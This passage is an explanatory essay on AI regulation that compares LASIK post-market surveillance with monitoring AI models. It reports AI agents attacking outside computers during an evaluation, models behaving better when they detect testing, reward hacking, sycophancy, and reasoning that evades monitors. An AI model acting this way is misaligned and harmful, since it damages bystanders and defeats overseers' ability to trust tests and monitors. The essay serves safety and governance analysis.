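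A registry of OpenAI's customers would not have helped here, because Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander. There is also no obvious denominator for a rate of harm, because almost anything connected to the internet is exposed to an agent that can break into computers. Researchers would have to count attacks instead of following a list of users. Post-market surveillance that began only when a product went on sale would also miss this harm, because the agents caused it during an evaluation. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug that fails in development usually sits on a shelf and endangers nobody. An AI model can do damage before release, or somebody can steal it.

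Harm from AI systems can also spread from one victim to the next. An agent that takes over a computer may use it to attack others, and a false claim can keep circulating after the chatbot that produced it has been corrected. Medicine has experience with harms that spread, as in vaccines and infectious disease, but LASIK doesn't show how to handle them because ectasia is not contagious.

### Behaviour under observation

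A laser removes the same amount of tissue from a patient in a trial as from anyone else. Some AI models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave better during tests, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a laser.

Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem, but people must still be able to see what the model is doing. One of the most useful methods has been to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Lindsey reports growing concern that this reasoning will become less informative, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

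The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the best could become less effective as AI develops. Ophthalmologists' instruments, by contrast, have improved since the 1990s, and the cornea hasn't become harder to scan. An AI company would therefore need to check its monitors again with each new model, even if they worked well on the last one.

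### When the first failure is one too many

All surveillance relies on data from people who have already been harmed. In the LASIK trigger example, 16 cases of ectasia would have prompted a review. Those 16 patients would have been harmed, but the review could have protected many thousands of later patients, and each patient had chosen surgery knowing it carried some risk.

The number of cases needed to recognise a harm matters much more when each case is severe. If a single failure could kill 10,000 people, even a monitoring system that raised the alarm after one case might do so only after 10,000 deaths. A record without failures would not provide enough reassurance either. If a country would accept at most a one in 1,000 chance of such a failure each year, then by the rule of three it would need 3,000 years without one to show that it had met this standard.

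In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the small losses in July can't confirm it. But the damage would have to happen before the forecast could be confirmed, so the decision has to depend on evidence available beforehand.

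Some of that evidence can come from near misses. The Hugging Face incident did little economic damage, but it showed that agents could cooperate in an attack, so developers can test for this. Companies can also count how often their safeguards stop something dangerous. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail once in a million attempts, and the company can estimate that figure from single failures that do no harm. But if one attempt in 1,000 uses a method that defeats all three, the true chance is about 1,000 times higher. Safeguards built on copies of one model could easily share a weakness, so a company should test them together as well as separately.

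The rest must come from testing and reasoning before release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would require a developer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before development begins. It takes aviation, drugs and nuclear power as models. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours approval regulation for the most capable models, but recommends several preparatory steps first. But nobody can test for a danger they haven't imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that banks underwent stress tests before 2008, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake, a regulator imposing the harshest restriction because somebody has imagined a terrible outcome.

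Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower overall pace. The fourth addresses a problem that LASIK never had, in which AI builds its own successor and development moves faster than people can check it. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. The pause gives testers more time, but it is voluntary, doesn't bind Anthropic's competitors, and doesn't prevent harm from agents that a company runs internally.

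A regulator with the power to refuse approval could make such a pause compulsory. The US government considered something like this in 2026. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that in May Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, spoke of releasing AI models after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". But the executive order that followed created only a voluntary scheme. A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, explains that developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Thirty days may be enough to test whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, the order's main concern, but it is too short to observe a slow harm.

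In July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The alternatives rely more on the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes growing interest in a body like FINRA, which the financial industry funds to supervise American stockbrokers. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that in October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton again called for FDA-style approval.

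Audits could provide much of the same evidence as an approval system, but an auditor can only advise against a release. For most harms that may not matter much, because a company can correct a product after an audit finds a fault. But somebody other than the developer needs the power to prevent a release when a failure would be irreversible.

### What makes AI easier to monitor

For less severe harms, AI companies have advantages over eye clinics. A company that keeps complete logs can examine every recorded use of its product, whereas a clinic sees only the patients who come back. The company can also repeat a conversation exactly and repair every copy of a model that it runs itself.

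The largest difference is sample size. Detecting a doubling of the ectasia rate between two lasers would take about 30,000 patients in each group, and the cases would take years to appear. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain kind of dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies, and a new version doubles that rate. By the same formula, a company would need about 235,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. ChatGPT users sent about 29,000 messages a second in mid-2025, and at that rate the company would collect the replies for both versions in 16 seconds. Even if the program grading the replies wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, the company would need only 27 seconds of traffic.

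Grading is also cheap. If a conversation contains 2,000 tokens and a grading model costs $1 per million tokens, grading a million conversations costs $2,000, roughly the price of LASIK on one eye in the United States. The company can repeat this every day and can search old conversations for newly defined harms. Surgeons can also reread old corneal maps, but they can't go back and measure how stiff a cornea was before they cut it.

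Some monitors work while the model is running. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It then trained small programs, called probes, that detect this signal in real time and are cheap enough to use on a large scale. A comparable instrument for LASIK would measure the cornea continuously and warn the patient as soon as it began to stretch.

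AI developers can also plant failures to estimate how much their monitoring misses. A clinic can't test its scanner this way, because it would have to give healthy people keratoconus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and AI agents with the tool were better at investigating what was wrong than those without it. A company can similarly add 300 conversations containing a known harm to its logs. If the monitor finds all of them, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1% for harms of that kind. Planted examples are probably easier to find than real ones, so the true rate could be higher.

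Repair is also much faster for AI systems. Randleman's risk score appeared ten years after the first report of ectasia following LASIK, and surgeons had treated millions of eyes in the meantime. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within four days of starting to release it. A company can change every copy of a model within a day, which allows fast repair but also correlated failure, because a faulty update reaches every copy.

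These advantages apply mainly to harms that are visible in what the model did. To find other harms, companies have to ask users. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes interviews in which nearly 81,000 users discussed their hopes and fears about AI, but a single interview can't show how someone changes over several years. An AI company may therefore know little more about slow harms to its users than an eye clinic knows about slow harms to its patients, despite having far more data.

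### Which harms surveillance can catch in time

Surveillance catches a harm in time if it lets someone act before most of the damage is done. The table assumes that the developer runs the model and keeps the logs. Most of the answers in the table would be worse for a model that users download and run themselves.

| Harm | Can surveillance catch it in time? | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
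| Dangerous or flattering replies | Usually, within days | Grading large samples of conversations; restoring an earlier version |
| An agent deletes a customer's data | Usually, if failures are independent | Customers reporting the loss; records of what the agent did |
| A hiring program rejects good applicants from one group | Yes, if somebody combines data from many employers | Access to the applicants' characteristics and qualifications |
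| A user becomes dependent or deluded over months | Partly, and too late for the first users | Linking each person's conversations; surveys or health records |
| An intruder exploits a flaw in AI-written software years later | Rarely | A record of which model wrote the program; searching for similar flaws elsewhere |
| A shared trigger makes every copy fail at once | Not the first time | Testing likely triggers; using different models; limiting what each copy can do |
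| Agents attack outside computers on a large scale | Only if smaller incidents come first | Acting on near misses; restricting agents' access during development |
| A single failure causes mass deaths or can't be reversed | No | Safety cases, independent testing and the power to stop a release |
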